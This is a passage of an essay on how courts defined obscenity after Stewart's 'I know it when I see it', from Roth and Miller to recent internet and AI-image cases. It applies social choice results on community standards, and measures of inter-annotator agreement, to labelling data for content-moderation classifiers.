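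Weaver had read the decisions in order, and they seemed uncertain and inconsistent to him. To test that impression, he ranked the twelve cases by the share of justices who had voted for the defendant. If all the justices ranked the cases the same way and differed only in where they drew the line, each would vote for the defendant in every case up to some point in the ranking and against the defendant in every case after it. This would be like applying nine thresholds to the scores of a single classifier.

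Only six votes broke the pattern. Harlan cast five of them, which didn't fit because the ranking ignored his distinction between state and federal laws. Warren cast the sixth, in *Jacobellis*. Weaver's statistic was the proportion of consistent votes, leaving out nearly unanimous cases. The justices scored 0.93, above the conventional minimum of 0.90.

If the pattern is real, it is the best evidence in the record for Stewart's side. It would mean that the justices broadly agreed on which material was more objectionable and disagreed only about where to set the limit. But Weaver doubted the method. He had ranked the cases by the same votes the ranking was supposed to explain, which guarantees some fit. Only eight cases had two or more dissenters, and the usual minimum is ten. A ranking made by outsiders before anyone counted the votes would have been more convincing.

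Hagle used a statistical model to predict the Court's obscenity decisions from features of the cases. Three broad variables accounted for 86% of the decisions, and the medium of the material had little or no effect. How much the model improves on guessing depends on the base rate, the share of cases that went the more common way. If 60% did, always guessing that outcome would produce 40 errors in 100 cases, compared with the model's 14, so the model would remove 65% of the errors. If 80% did, it would remove only 30%. In Weaver's smaller, earlier set, the defendant's side won eight of twelve cases, so the same accuracy would remove about 58% of the errors.

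Even if the justices' votes could be predicted accurately, that would not show that they shared a concept. A justice who always voted for the publisher and another who always voted for the state would both be perfectly predictable. Epstein and Segal, in *Trumping the First Amendment?*, studied disputes from 1953 to 2004 that turned only on First Amendment claims, and found that the more liberal a justice was, the more likely that justice was to side with the person claiming the right. Anyone who knew the justices' politics could therefore predict their votes better than chance without seeing the films. Ryan (2004), in *Judicial Enforcers?*, reports that Hagle found two other influences on the Court's decisions, the region a case came from and the lower court's ruling. Neither is a feature of the material, although the lower court's ruling may carry some information about it. Neither would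 have helped a publisher much in deciding what to print, because there is no lower court ruling until someone has brought a case.

Federal appeals courts allow a cleaner test because they assign three judges to each case at random. If trained judges all recognised the same thing, it would hardly matter which judges were assigned. *How do rights revolutions occur?*, by Chen and Yeh, analysed 175 obscenity rulings from 1958 to 2008. Democratic appointees were about 10 percentage points more likely than Republican appointees to vote for free expression. Replacing an all-Republican panel with an all-Democratic one raised the chance of a ruling for free expression by 26 points, after controls for the court, the year and the mix of available judges. A gap that large means the other panel would decide at least 26 cases in 100 differently. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of very roughly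 4 to 48 points. Without the controls, it falls to 16 points and is not statistically significant at the usual level.

Party alone accounts for only about 1% of the variation in individual votes. Chen and Yeh also found that having no religious affiliation and having attended an elite school helped predict a judge's rulings for free expression. Ryan describes a similar result for state supreme courts, where judges' votes were related to their religion but not to the type of material.

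The appeals in Chen and Yeh's study are a poor sample of all the material judges might have to recognise. Appeals courts mostly hear cases that raise a new legal issue, and about two-thirds of the rulings in the study went against free expression. The study also recorded whether a judge put free expression above the state's interest in protecting people from speech, and a judge could recognise a film as hard-core and still vote to protect it. The results therefore count against the claim that trained people are consistent in contested cases, but they don't show how well judges agree about material so plainly obscene, or so plainly innocent, that nobody takes it to an appeals court. Stewart's claim to know it when he saw it was about these plain cases.

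### Back to a definition

Two years after *Jacobellis*, Stewart described hard-core pornography in a footnote to his *Ginzburg* dissent, using a description from the government's brief. It covered photographs and films "with no pretense of artistic value" that graphically show sexual intercourse, comic-strip drawings of similar acts, and booklets that describe them with no attempt at character or literary merit. This list of typical contents is not a definition, and someone still has to decide what counts as a pretence of artistic value, but a bookseller could learn far more from it than from what Stewart wrote in *Jacobellis*.

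In *Miller v. California* (1973), a majority of the Court agreed on a definition for the first time since *Roth*, as Wardlaw, in *Miller v. California*, notes. The test, which Hagle quotes in full, has three parts, and a work is obscene only if it meets all of them:

- The average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to prurient interest.
- The work depicts or describes, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that the state's law specifically defines.
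- The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The requirement that state law name the conduct in advance directly addresses the complaint about fair warning. Chief Justice Warren Burger, who wrote the opinion, illustrated the new definition with sample wording for such laws, including patently offensive depictions of "ultimate sexual acts, normal or perverted, actual or simulated". The definition also retained Stewart's category. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Obscenity and Indecency*, most pornography is not legally obscene, because obscene material must at a minimum show patently offensive "hard core" sexual conduct.

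In the third part, the majority changed what counted as obscene as well as describing it. Before *Miller*, Brennan's group had protected any work that was not "utterly" without social value, and a publisher can nearly always find some. *Miller* required serious value, which made convictions easier.

Stewart did not accept the new test. He joined Brennan's dissents in *Miller* and the Atlanta case, and joined him again later that year in *Gay Times, Inc. v. Louisiana* (1973). Brennan had written the *Roth* definition but gave up on it after 16 years. He thought that governments should not ban sexual material for obscenity at all, at least when no children or unwilling adults are exposed to it. His argument did not require him to deny that people can recognise obscenity. He wrote in the Atlanta case that agreeing that obscenity exists was "still a long and painful step" from agreeing on a workable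 definition. He thought the Court had no tools sensitive enough to separate obscenity from protected speech, so attempts to suppress obscenity would also suppress protected speech. In classifier terms, Brennan was worried about false positives, and he responded by greatly restricting what a positive verdict could be used for.

The Court soon had to test its definition on a film. A jury in Albany, Georgia, had convicted a cinema manager, Billy Jenkins, for showing *Carnal Knowledge*, a Hollywood drama with Jack Nicholson. The verdict came before *Miller*, but the justices applied the new test in *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974) and unanimously reversed the conviction. William Rehnquist wrote that juries do not have "unbridled discretion" to decide what is patently offensive, and that the justices' "own viewing of the film" had satisfied them that *Carnal Knowledge* was not. The film contained some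 nudity, but nudity alone was not enough to make it obscene. Brennan, in an opinion that Stewart joined, wrote that the Court was still deciding obscenity case by case.

Brennan was right about that, since the justices had again decided the case by watching the film. But they could now name the condition the film failed to meet, which they never did in a *Redrup* reversal. A cinema manager who read *Jenkins* learned something about other films with nude scenes. A vague definition can be useful even if it decides few cases by itself, because judges can explain their decisions by referring to its parts.

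There is less evidence that *Miller* made lower courts more consistent. Ryan examined federal obscenity decisions from 1957 to 1998 and found that most lower court opinions did not formally follow *Roth* or *Miller*, except in cases that depended on the material itself. *Miller* influenced the votes of appeals judges but had less effect on trial judges. Chen and Yeh likewise found that the share of appeals rulings for free expression declined after 1973. That decline may mean only that judges had adopted a stricter threshold, which they could do without agreeing more about individual works. Party also continued to influence the rulings in both of the overlapping periods they compared, 1973 to 1993 and 1980 to 2000, when *Miller* was the governing test.

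### Websites, bills and generated images

*Miller* also shapes newer laws about the internet. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld, six to three, a Texas law that requires commercial websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The law defines such material by adapting the three parts of *Miller* to minors. The operator of a large site therefore has to estimate what share of its library meets a test that courts developed by looking at one work at a time. The justices argued about how much the state may burden adults who want to see such material, and did not go through particular images to show which ones the definition covers.

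In May 2025, Senator Mike Lee and Representative Mary Miller introduced the Interstate Obscenity Definition Act, which would remove community standards and patent offensiveness from the federal test. It would cover depictions of sexual acts made with the "objective intent to arouse, titillate, or gratify" someone's sexual desires, if the work as a whole appeals to prurient interest and lacks serious value. This definition would probably cover much ordinary pornography that is lawful now. Applying it would still require judgment, because someone would have to infer an image's purpose from the image and its setting. A developer using NVIDIA's description of sexual content, which also refers to purpose, has to make the same inference.

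Prosecutors now rely on the old obscenity test in criminal cases over AI-generated images. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on virtual child pornography, which involves no real child, partly because the ban also covered material that was not obscene. Prosecutors can still use a federal law against obscene images of minors, which applies even if the minor does not exist. They used it in *United States v. Anderegg*, accusing a Wisconsin man of making such images with an image generator and sending some to a boy.

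In February 2025, the trial judge dismissed the charge of possessing the images, but the charges of producing and distributing them remained. The judge relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. The government appealed the dismissal. A jury in such a case has to apply *Miller* to images that are not photographs, and the same image may be lawful to keep at home but criminal to send. A filter that is given only the image cannot make that distinction, and the law also limits how far developers may use such images to test a filter.

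## Whose standard: combining many people's judgments

A jury that applies the *Miller* test to a generated image must judge prurient interest and patent offensiveness by its community's standards, not its own taste. Obscenity law thus tries to avoid Stewart's problem by attributing the standard to a community instead of one judge. Someone must still decide who belongs to the community and how to combine its members' views into one verdict. The Supreme Court has argued at length about the first question and said almost nothing about the second. A company that asks three people to label each item and keeps the majority's label has answered both questions, perhaps without realizing it.

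### Which community

The idea goes back to Judge Learned Hand, who suggested in 1913 that "obscene" should mark the point a community had reached in "the compromise between candor and shame". In the Supreme Court case *Jacobellis*, Brennan took Hand's community to be society at large, whose standards change over time but not from town to town. He also argued that a local ban spreads, because once the Court had upheld a conviction in one place, only "a hardy person" would sell the same book anywhere else. Warren answered that there was "no provable 'national standard'", and that nobody could reasonably expect local courts to divine one.

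Nine years later, in *Miller v. California*, the majority sided with Warren. Burger wrote that the nation was "simply too big and too diverse" for one standard, and that Maine and Mississippi need not accept what Las Vegas and New York tolerate. He also turned Brennan's argument around, arguing that a national standard would keep some works out of places that would accept them. Both men had a point, because when places disagree, any single standard is too strict for some and too lax for others.

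In *Hamling v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a judge need not tell jurors which area counts as their community, and that no expert need testify about the community's views (Albert, *Imagine a Community*, 2023). Ronald Steiner's article on community standards in The First Amendment Encyclopedia cites two lawyers who complained that juries in the same courthouse, before the same judge and within weeks of each other, had reached opposite verdicts on the same film. Jurors may also misjudge their neighbours. In 2003, a video shop owner in Provo, Utah, won an acquittal by showing how many adult films local people ordered on cable and in hotels.

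The internet made local standards much harder for publishers to follow, because a bookseller can refuse to ship to Mississippi but a website is available everywhere. In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2002), the Supreme Court held that relying on local standards did not by itself make an internet law unconstitutional. Justice Stephen Breyer warned that local standards could give "the most puritan of communities" a "heckler's Internet veto" over everyone else. Federal appeals courts later split, with the Ninth Circuit requiring a national standard for online obscenity in 2009 and the Eleventh Circuit keeping the local one in 2010.

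Albert sees the same dispute in online moderation. When Facebook first published its rules in 2009, it called them "community standards", although one set of rules covered many countries. Albert argues that payment companies now set the effective standard for sexual material by telling websites what words and acts they may sell. Mastercard's rules use the phrase "patently offensive" from obscenity law but do not refer to any community. Communities can still set stricter standards, but hardly more lenient ones. This is close to the uniform standard Brennan wanted, except that no jury or court applies it.

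### How far people differ

Local standards would work best if people in one place mostly agreed. *A Universal Standard for Obscenity?* (Fix, 2016) tested for such agreement among about 400 students at Georgia State University. They rated six descriptions of sexual images, from a nude woman to sadomasochistic or violent sex, on a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 6 (very appropriate). Everyone first rated them for personal viewing. A random half then rated them for viewing by adults in general, and the other half for a relevant educational setting.

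Fix counted 75% agreement as a consensus and also tried a 65% threshold. For adults in general, none of the six descriptions reached 55% agreement either way. The students agreed more about what was appropriate for themselves, and at least 75% thought two of the six were inappropriate for them to view.

A class of students earning extra credit does not represent a community well, and nearly 40% admitted that they might not be fully truthful when a question made them uncomfortable. Fix expects a real community to agree even less, which seems plausible for a large city. He also found a correlation of 0.75 between what students thought appropriate for themselves and for adults in general, and he doubts that jurors could set their own views aside. He asked students what they thought other adults should view, but a juror has to estimate what other adults think, so the survey does not quite test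 whether jurors could do this.

### A theorem about community standards

In *The Problem of Obscenity*, Alan Miller (2024), a professor of law and economics, asked whether a court could work out a community's standard if it knew what every member thought of every work. He used social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine individual opinions.

His model starts with every book, film and picture that anyone has made or could make. A standard sorts these works into forbidden and permitted. Two people who would give the same verdict on every work have the same standard, even if their reasons differ. A person or the community may have any standard except one that forbids all works, because that would leave no freedom of speech. An aggregation rule must combine people's standards into one for the community, whichever allowed standards they hold.

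Alan Miller asks four things of such a rule:

- Homogeneity: if everyone has exactly the same standard, it is the community's standard.
- Responsiveness: if some people come to permit more works and nobody comes to permit fewer, the community does not forbid anything it used to permit.
- Anonymity: if two people trade standards, the community's standard stays the same, so nobody's opinion carries extra weight.
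- Neutrality: if everyone swaps their verdicts on two works, the community's verdicts on those works swap too. The same holds for two groups of works of equal size. Any difference in how the community treats works must come from its members and not from the rule.

Only the unanimity rule, which forbids a work only if every person would forbid it, satisfies all four. Prosecutors could hardly ever use it, because a defendant who lived in the community and honestly saw nothing wrong with the film would have to go free.

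Majority voting looks like the obvious alternative. It fails because it can forbid everything. Divide all works into three equal groups, and suppose that each of three people permits a different one:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | permits | forbids | forbids |
| Bob | forbids | permits | forbids |
| Carla | forbids | forbids | permits |
| Majority | forbids | forbids | forbids |

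Each person permits a third of all works, but two of the three people object to any given work. Raising the quota does not solve this unless it requires unanimity. If n people each permit a different one of n equal groups of works, every work has one supporter and n − 1 opponents, so a rule that forbids a work on q votes forbids everything for any q from 1 to n − 1. In a town of 1,000 people, even a rule that requires 999 votes to forbid a work can forbid every work.

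This eliminates every quota short of unanimity, but someone might still invent a cleverer rule. The proof rules that out, using an arrangement much like the one in the table:

1. Take a work that everyone forbids. Let each person become more tolerant, until all of them permit whatever anyone permitted before. They now share one standard, which still forbids the work, so by homogeneity the community forbids it. Going back to the original standards makes people stricter, and by responsiveness this cannot make the work permitted.
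2. Now take a work that Ann permits. Let everyone become stricter, until each person permits only a small group of works. The groups are equal in size and do not overlap, and Ann's still contains the work.
3. Swapping works within one group changes nobody's standard, so by neutrality the whole group gets the same verdict. Swapping Ann's group with Bob's should swap the community's verdicts on them. But all that has happened is that Ann and Bob have traded standards, so by anonymity the verdicts stay put. The two groups must therefore have the same verdict, and so must all the others.
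4. By step 1, the community forbids everything outside these groups. If it forbade the groups too, it would forbid all works, which no standard may do. So it permits them, including Ann's work. Going back to the original standards makes people more tolerant, and by responsiveness the work stays permitted.

The table shows the special case in which the groups together cover all works.

Attempts to repair majority voting each break one of the axioms. One repair is to follow the majority unless it would forbid everything, and in that case to forbid only works that everyone would forbid. In the table, this rule permits all works, since each has a supporter. If Bob then becomes more tolerant and also permits Group A, that group has a majority in its favour, so the exception no longer applies and the rule forbids Groups B and C. Nobody has become stricter, but two-thirds of all works have gone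 from permitted to forbidden, which violates responsiveness. Always permitting one particular work, such as the Bible, would instead violate neutrality, and letting the president permit works against the majority's wishes would violate anonymity.

Alan Miller concludes that community standards "do not exist". This is stronger than what he proved, since a court could choose a rule that breaks one axiom and accept the consequences. One objection to his starting point is that American law already protects works with serious value, so a community could forbid everything else without ending free speech. Miller replies that people's standards concern all works, and that not every work can be obscene because "obscene" means much worse than average. The second reply has some force for obscenity, but less for a company's own rules, since a drawing app for children can sensibly forbid every sexual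 image it receives.

### What follows for majority labels

The 2024 article is about obscenity law and does not discuss classifiers, but the theorem can be applied to them by treating works as items and people as labellers. Many datasets use the rule that fails in the table. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), for example, three crowd workers labelled each election-related post, and the majority's label became the ground truth.

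There is a decent case for majority voting. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), which combines labels from eleven language models, points out that voting is simple and needs no training data, and cites evidence that it beats more complex statistical methods when there are 10 to 20 fairly good labellers. If three labellers are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. But this calculation assumes that each item has a right answer and that disagreement is error. If Ann and Bob disagree because they have different standards, the vote only shows which standard has more supporters.

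Majority voting is unlikely to forbid everything in ordinary moderation, because people allow most of what they see. If five labellers each flag at most 10% of the traffic, they cast at most 50 flags per 100 items. A majority needs three flags on the same item, so it can flag at most 16 items in 100, which is still more than any of the five would flag alone. A developer who can rule out extreme disagreement, or who would accept a filter that blocks a whole narrow category, can therefore use majority voting without worrying much about the result in the table.

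Requiring unanimity would miss far more violations. If each labeller independently flags a clear violation 95% of the time, five labellers all flag it 77% of the time, and twenty do so only 36% of the time. A filter trained on those labels would learn to let many clear violations pass.

A more likely problem with majority labels is that they may not fit anyone's standard. In *The Limits of Tolerance*, Alan Miller (2026) considers items that people can place on a line, and gives the example of judging whether an AI model's answers lean too far left or right. Suppose one evaluator accepts answers from 1 to 6 on such a scale, another accepts 2 to 3, and a third accepts 4 to 5. A majority accepts answers from 2 to 3 and from 4 to 5, but only the first evaluator accepts those between 3 and 4. A classifier trained on the majority's labels would learn to reject the middle and accept both sides of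 it, which none of the three evaluators wants.

### Giving up equal treatment of items

The line also makes a solution possible. The median rule accepts everything between the middle of the three lower limits, 2, and the middle of the three upper limits, 5. It belongs to a family that Alan Miller calls endpoint rules. With n people, an endpoint rule uses the p-th lowest lower limit and the q-th highest upper limit, where p + q is at most n + 1. These rules treat people equally and satisfy responsiveness, but they weaken neutrality because they depend on the order of the items and no longer treat all items as interchangeable.

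For a category like explicit images, where only the upper limit matters, each labeller could name the highest score they would accept. If five people name 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the median is 0.6, and a majority objects to everything above it. The median is also hard to manipulate. If the strictest labeller pretends to want a threshold of 0, the average drops from 0.62 to 0.56, but the median stays at 0.6.

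This requires everyone to accept the same order. In his 2024 article, Alan Miller quotes the legal scholar Bret Boyce's objection that "a single dimension of tolerance does not exist". For instance, the medical image from the earlier example scores 8 for explicitness and 8 for seriousness. People who care about context will rank it below a cruder image that scores 6 and 4, while others will rank it above. Combining the two scores into one number settles that dispute before anybody votes. Weaver's ranking of the obscenity cases is only weak evidence that people share an order.

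A platform can also exempt some items, such as material from medical textbooks, as American law exempts works of serious value. Exemptions are easy to explain to users, but they again move the decision to whoever writes the list.

### Giving up equal weight

A developer may have good reasons to give some people's labels more weight. A doctor knows more than most people about whether an answer on drug doses is dangerous, and members of a group know more than outsiders do about how the group uses a word. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) treat combining labels as a social choice problem. They accept that some stakeholders may deserve more weight, and add that the weights should be decided democratically. They also point out that people who never label anything, such as a platform's users, may have views about the labels.

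Suppose nine people label a post that contains a slur which the group it targets has begun to use about itself. All three labellers from that group allow the post. Five of the other six flag it. Four common ways of handling the votes lead to different results:

| Method | Result for this post | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Violating, by 5 to 4 | Who the nine labellers are |
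| Expert ruling, with group members as the experts | Allowed, by 3 to 0 | Who counts as an expert |
| Separate standards | Allowed in the group's own forum, violating elsewhere | Which standard governs each audience |
| Full spread of votes | 56% "violating" | How large a share is enough to block |

The majority verdict depends heavily on who is recruited. If two more labellers from the targeted group joined and agreed with the first three, the vote would go 6 to 5 the other way. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on labelling, calls majority voting a site of discrimination because it treats minority views as noise. That charge is fair when a vote overrules the people who best understand the item, but weaker when labellers who understand it equally well disagree, since any single verdict then overrules someone.

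Letting experts decide violates anonymity, unless the developer defines the community as the experts. A single expert always produces a usable standard that satisfies the other three axioms. A panel of experts must combine its votes, so it can run into the same problems as any other group. The obscenity cases also give some reason for caution, since the judges' party affiliations helped predict their votes.

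Using separate standards for different groups resembles *Miller*'s reliance on local communities. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which studies this kind of reclaimed language, argues that disagreement between labellers reflects their social position and is not noise. Developers need not sort labellers by demographic group. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups them by how often they agree with one another and trains a model on the groups' labels. This predicted subjective labels better than majority voting or a separate model for each labeller. Even with accurate predictions, a platform must still decide which group's verdict to enforce, and a post that several groups can read raises the same difficulty as a website visible in both Mississippi and New York.

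One compromise is to add each group's objections to the majority's. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that most demographic groups had rules that marked as unsafe some items the majority had called safe. It proposes adding these rules to the model trained on majority labels. The rules can only make the model stricter, so in effect any one group can forbid an item. If the groups were Ann, Bob and Carla, the model would forbid everything. It also wouldn't help the group in the slur example, which wants a more lenient filter.

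### Keeping the votes

The developer can also train the classifier on the votes themselves instead of a single label. For the post above, the penalty becomes −(5/9 × ln p + 4/9 × ln(1 − p)), where p is the classifier's score, and it is smallest when p is 5/9, or about 0.56. The score then estimates the share of labellers who would flag the item. With a classifier trained this way, the developer who asked what a score of 50% for sexual content meant could have been told that an estimated half of labellers would flag the item.

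Majority labels hide how much people agreed. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) sorts the items in four moderation datasets by the size of the winning vote, from unanimity down to cases where the most popular label had half the votes or fewer. The mix differed significantly between datasets, so a "majority label" in one may rest on much broader agreement than in another. Some researchers leave out the hardest items. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026), five people chose between "safe", "unsafe" and "uncertain". The comparison with the majority covered only items on which "safe" or "unsafe" won, leaving out those on which "uncertain" won or no label came out ahead.

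A filter that has learned the full spread of people's judgments still has to block each post or let it through. One way is to set a threshold for the share of people who would forbid the post. A threshold of 0.5 amounts to majority voting, and one close to 1 approaches unanimity. Keeping the votes lets a developer choose the threshold later and set it separately for each category, for example low for instructions on making weapons and high for rude jokes. But any threshold short of unanimity can, in principle, forbid everything.

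## When a label is reliable

Five flags from nine labellers make 56%, whether the other four found the post acceptable, misread it or pressed the wrong button. A developer who keeps every vote therefore keeps the slips along with the opinions. Calling labels "reliable" can mean any of these things:

- Self-consistency: the same labeller gives the item the same verdict on another day.
- Agreement: different labellers give it the same verdict.
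- Validity: the verdict matches what the rule-maker meant.

Most teams measure only agreement. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They argue that agreement is some evidence of consistency but not of validity. Self-consistency gets the least attention. They cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language technology reported measuring it, and one interviewee doubted that anybody ever had.

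Suppose the surgeons' image library asks two people to flag "explicit images". Both flag every clinical photograph, and would flag the same ones next month, but the library wanted to keep those photographs. People can therefore be self-consistent and agree perfectly while labeling items incorrectly. If each item has one correct yes-or-no label, two people who label it differently cannot both be right, so low agreement guarantees mistakes.

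Teams can also raise agreement by asking an easier question. Harvey and colleagues interviewed a researcher whose team had labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. The team merged interrupted exchanges into larger units because labellers then agreed more often. But it could no longer count how many times someone repeated a sexual claim about a woman, and repetition probably matters to a jury.

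People can be consistent in their own ratings without agreeing with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay, in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. Yet agreement between raters was only 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An instruction to block "anything similar to these" relies on the same kind of judgment, though the responses in the study were not moderation data.

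Stewart could have been just as consistent even if nobody shared his sense of the category. Having labellers judge the same items again also partly addresses Wittgenstein's worry about private standards. Stored verdicts can show that a labeller has judged an item differently the second time, but not which verdict was right.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Suppose two labellers, A and B, judge the same 1,000 model outputs:

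| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A passes | 10 | 960 | 970 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

They agree on 980 items, or 98%. But both pass nearly everything, so they would agree on most items even if they flagged at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Each labeller flags 3% of items and passes 97%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both flag 0.03 × 0.03 of the items and both pass 0.97 × 0.97, so p_e = 0.0009 + 0.9409 = 0.9418. Then κ = 0.0382 / 0.0582, or about 0.66. The labellers achieved about two-thirds of the agreement possible beyond chance.

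Even 0.66 may overstate how well the labellers agree. They disagree on half of the 40 items that at least one of them flagged. This is hard to see in the raw figure because it also counts the 960 items that both passed.

Kappa also depends on how common violations are. If A and B both flagged 490 items, both passed 490 and disagreed on the same 20, raw agreement would still be 98%, but kappa would be 0.96. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), a project on posts from Myanmar, gives the example of a batch of 100 posts, one of them hateful. One labeller finds it and the other passes everything, so they agree on 99% of the posts, but their kappa is 0. A reader can work out all of this from the four counts, but not from kappa alone.

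Researchers use Fleiss' kappa for more than two labellers and Krippendorff's alpha for rating scales or incomplete labels. They interpret both much like Cohen's kappa. There is no settled threshold for a good score, and the choice of items can matter more than the choice of statistic. For *HateCheck* (2020), a test suite for hate speech filters, trained labellers reached a kappa of 0.93 on 3,901 short test cases. Its makers wanted unambiguous paradigm cases, which people agree about, and they dropped the few that drew real disagreement, along with others from the same templates. Likewise, the two labellers in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) agreed on every post in the "safe" subset but disagreed about 163 in the "moderated" subset.

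Reddit threads are harder to label consistently. For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had three people per language judge whether comments might be toxic. The comments came from threads that a model had picked out as likely to contain hate speech. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.32 for German and Dutch to 0.60 for Turkish. Experts labelled the Dutch and English comments and students labelled the rest, but agreement was not systematically lower among the students.

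### Why labellers disagree

A developer cannot tell from a kappa of 0.66 why the 20 items were disputed, or whether anything went wrong. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes an earlier list of causes of disagreement: sloppiness, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. For content rules, it helps to divide ambiguity into unclear wording, which is a drafting fault, and vague categories, which are not.

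| Cause | Typical sign | Can better instructions cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The labeller reverses a verdict on a second look, even on easy items | Hardly; training, feedback and rest help more |
| Missing context | Labellers say they cannot tell, and converge once they see the thread or know the author | No; they need more information |
| Unclear policy wording | Labellers apply different rules, or read one rule in different ways | Yes |
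| Vague category | Labellers waver near the line but not on clear items | Partly, by drawing a line where there was none |
| Differing values | Each labeller is steady, and the same people clash over the same kind of item | They can align the labels but not the opinions |

*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) has good examples of two of these. In a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", one labeller may mark Berlin as a place and another as an organisation, and one more line in the instructions resolves the disagreement. A reclaimed slur may or may not be hate speech depending on who wrote it, and no rewording of the policy will reveal the author. Wording and context can also overlap. Chen and Zhang (2025) point out in *Case Law Grounding* that online communities rely on norms they never write down, so an outsider with the full rulebook may still misjudge a post.

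Values often come from experience. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found some form of disagreement on 85% of comments, and that people's own experience of harassment affected their judgments. Such people still hold their views even when instructed to set them aside.

Giving labellers some items twice is the simplest way to start separating the causes of disagreement. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) compares the most subjective tasks to naming a favourite ice cream flavour. Two people may answer differently, but each should give the same answer when asked again. A labeller who contradicts earlier verdicts on easy items is probably tired or careless. Harvey and colleagues also recommend repeats for telling unclear instructions from differing values. Repeats seem less useful for that, because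 someone who has settled on one reading of a rule will probably read it the same way again.

A more direct method is to ask labellers which rule they applied. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording the rule for every item, since most projects lose that information. If two labellers cite different rules, the policy may need to state which rule takes priority. If they cite the same rule and still disagree, the developer can look at its wording. A "cannot tell" button helps find items with too little context.

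Interviews take longer but reveal more. *Hatemoji* (2021) tests how well filters handle hateful emoji. Three people labelled its 3,930 invented cases, and at least one labeller disagreed with the others or called the case unrealistic in 289 of them. After interviewing each labeller, the researchers judged 119 of the 289 cases ambiguous or unrealistic and replaced them. So in about 41% of the disputed cases, the problem lay in the case rather than the labellers.

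Harvey and colleagues describe research on managers who treated all low agreement as error, rejected the work and refused to pay for it. Rejecting the work is unfair to the labellers and doesn't help if the instructions were unclear. Hiring more people doesn't necessarily help either. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) cites evidence that the share of dissenting labels usually stays the same even when many people label an item. A disagreement score can still pick out posts for review, as in *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), but that paper does not use the score to infer the cause of the disagreement.

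Labellers can give different answers without disagreeing. The English labellers of Schouten and colleagues reviewed their disputes about what 47 comments implied, having agreed on whether each comment was toxic. Depending on the question, they had given identical answers for 34% to 82% of the comments. After they corrected errors and counted different but compatible answers as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining differences came from readings that each labeller accepted as valid. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) prefers the word "variation" for such cases, because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. The exercise was small, and the labellers were judging their own mistakes. It also left out disputes over whether a comment was toxic, which is what a filter has to decide.

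### A labeller's own view or a given policy

Developers can prevent some of this confusion by deciding what they are asking. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish a descriptive approach, which asks labellers for their own view, from a prescriptive one, which asks them to apply a given policy. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

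| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The short definition produced labels no more reliable than asking people how they felt. The two groups also tended to disagree about the same posts, which suggests that the people given the definition fell back on their own views.

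In an older experiment, reported in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017), 25 people received Twitter's definition of hateful conduct and 31 did not. Agreement was poor, with alphas between 0.18 and 0.29. The share of people who called a given tweet hate speech was strongly correlated between the two groups (0.895). But people who had read the definition wanted to ban 33% of the tweets, compared with 18% in the other group.

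Short definitions seem to leave most of the interpretation to the labeller, much as *Roth* left it to the judge. Detailed guidelines did far better, although the experiment does not show which part of them helped. A kappa of 0.78 shows that people applied the guidelines similarly, but they may not have applied them as the writer intended. To check that, the writer has to label a sample too.

Labels that record labellers' own views show which items people dispute and who objects to what, so a company can use them to predict how users would react to a filter's decisions. But Röttger and colleagues warn that a representative picture may take dozens or even hundreds of labellers per item, and that an unusual opinion is hard to tell from an error. Such labels are also poorly suited to training a filter to follow one fixed policy.

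Policy labels suit that purpose. Every disagreement requires action, because either somebody misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. Outsiders can also read and criticise the policy. However, a policy takes time to write and to learn. In the Myanmar project, pairs of labellers worked through the same posts, and their average raw agreement rose from 69% to 93% over four rounds. No policy covers everything, so labellers still fill the gaps with their own judgment.

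Many datasets follow neither approach because their makers never decided which question they were asking. A juror under *Miller* has yet another task, which is to estimate the community's view.

### The ceiling on measured accuracy

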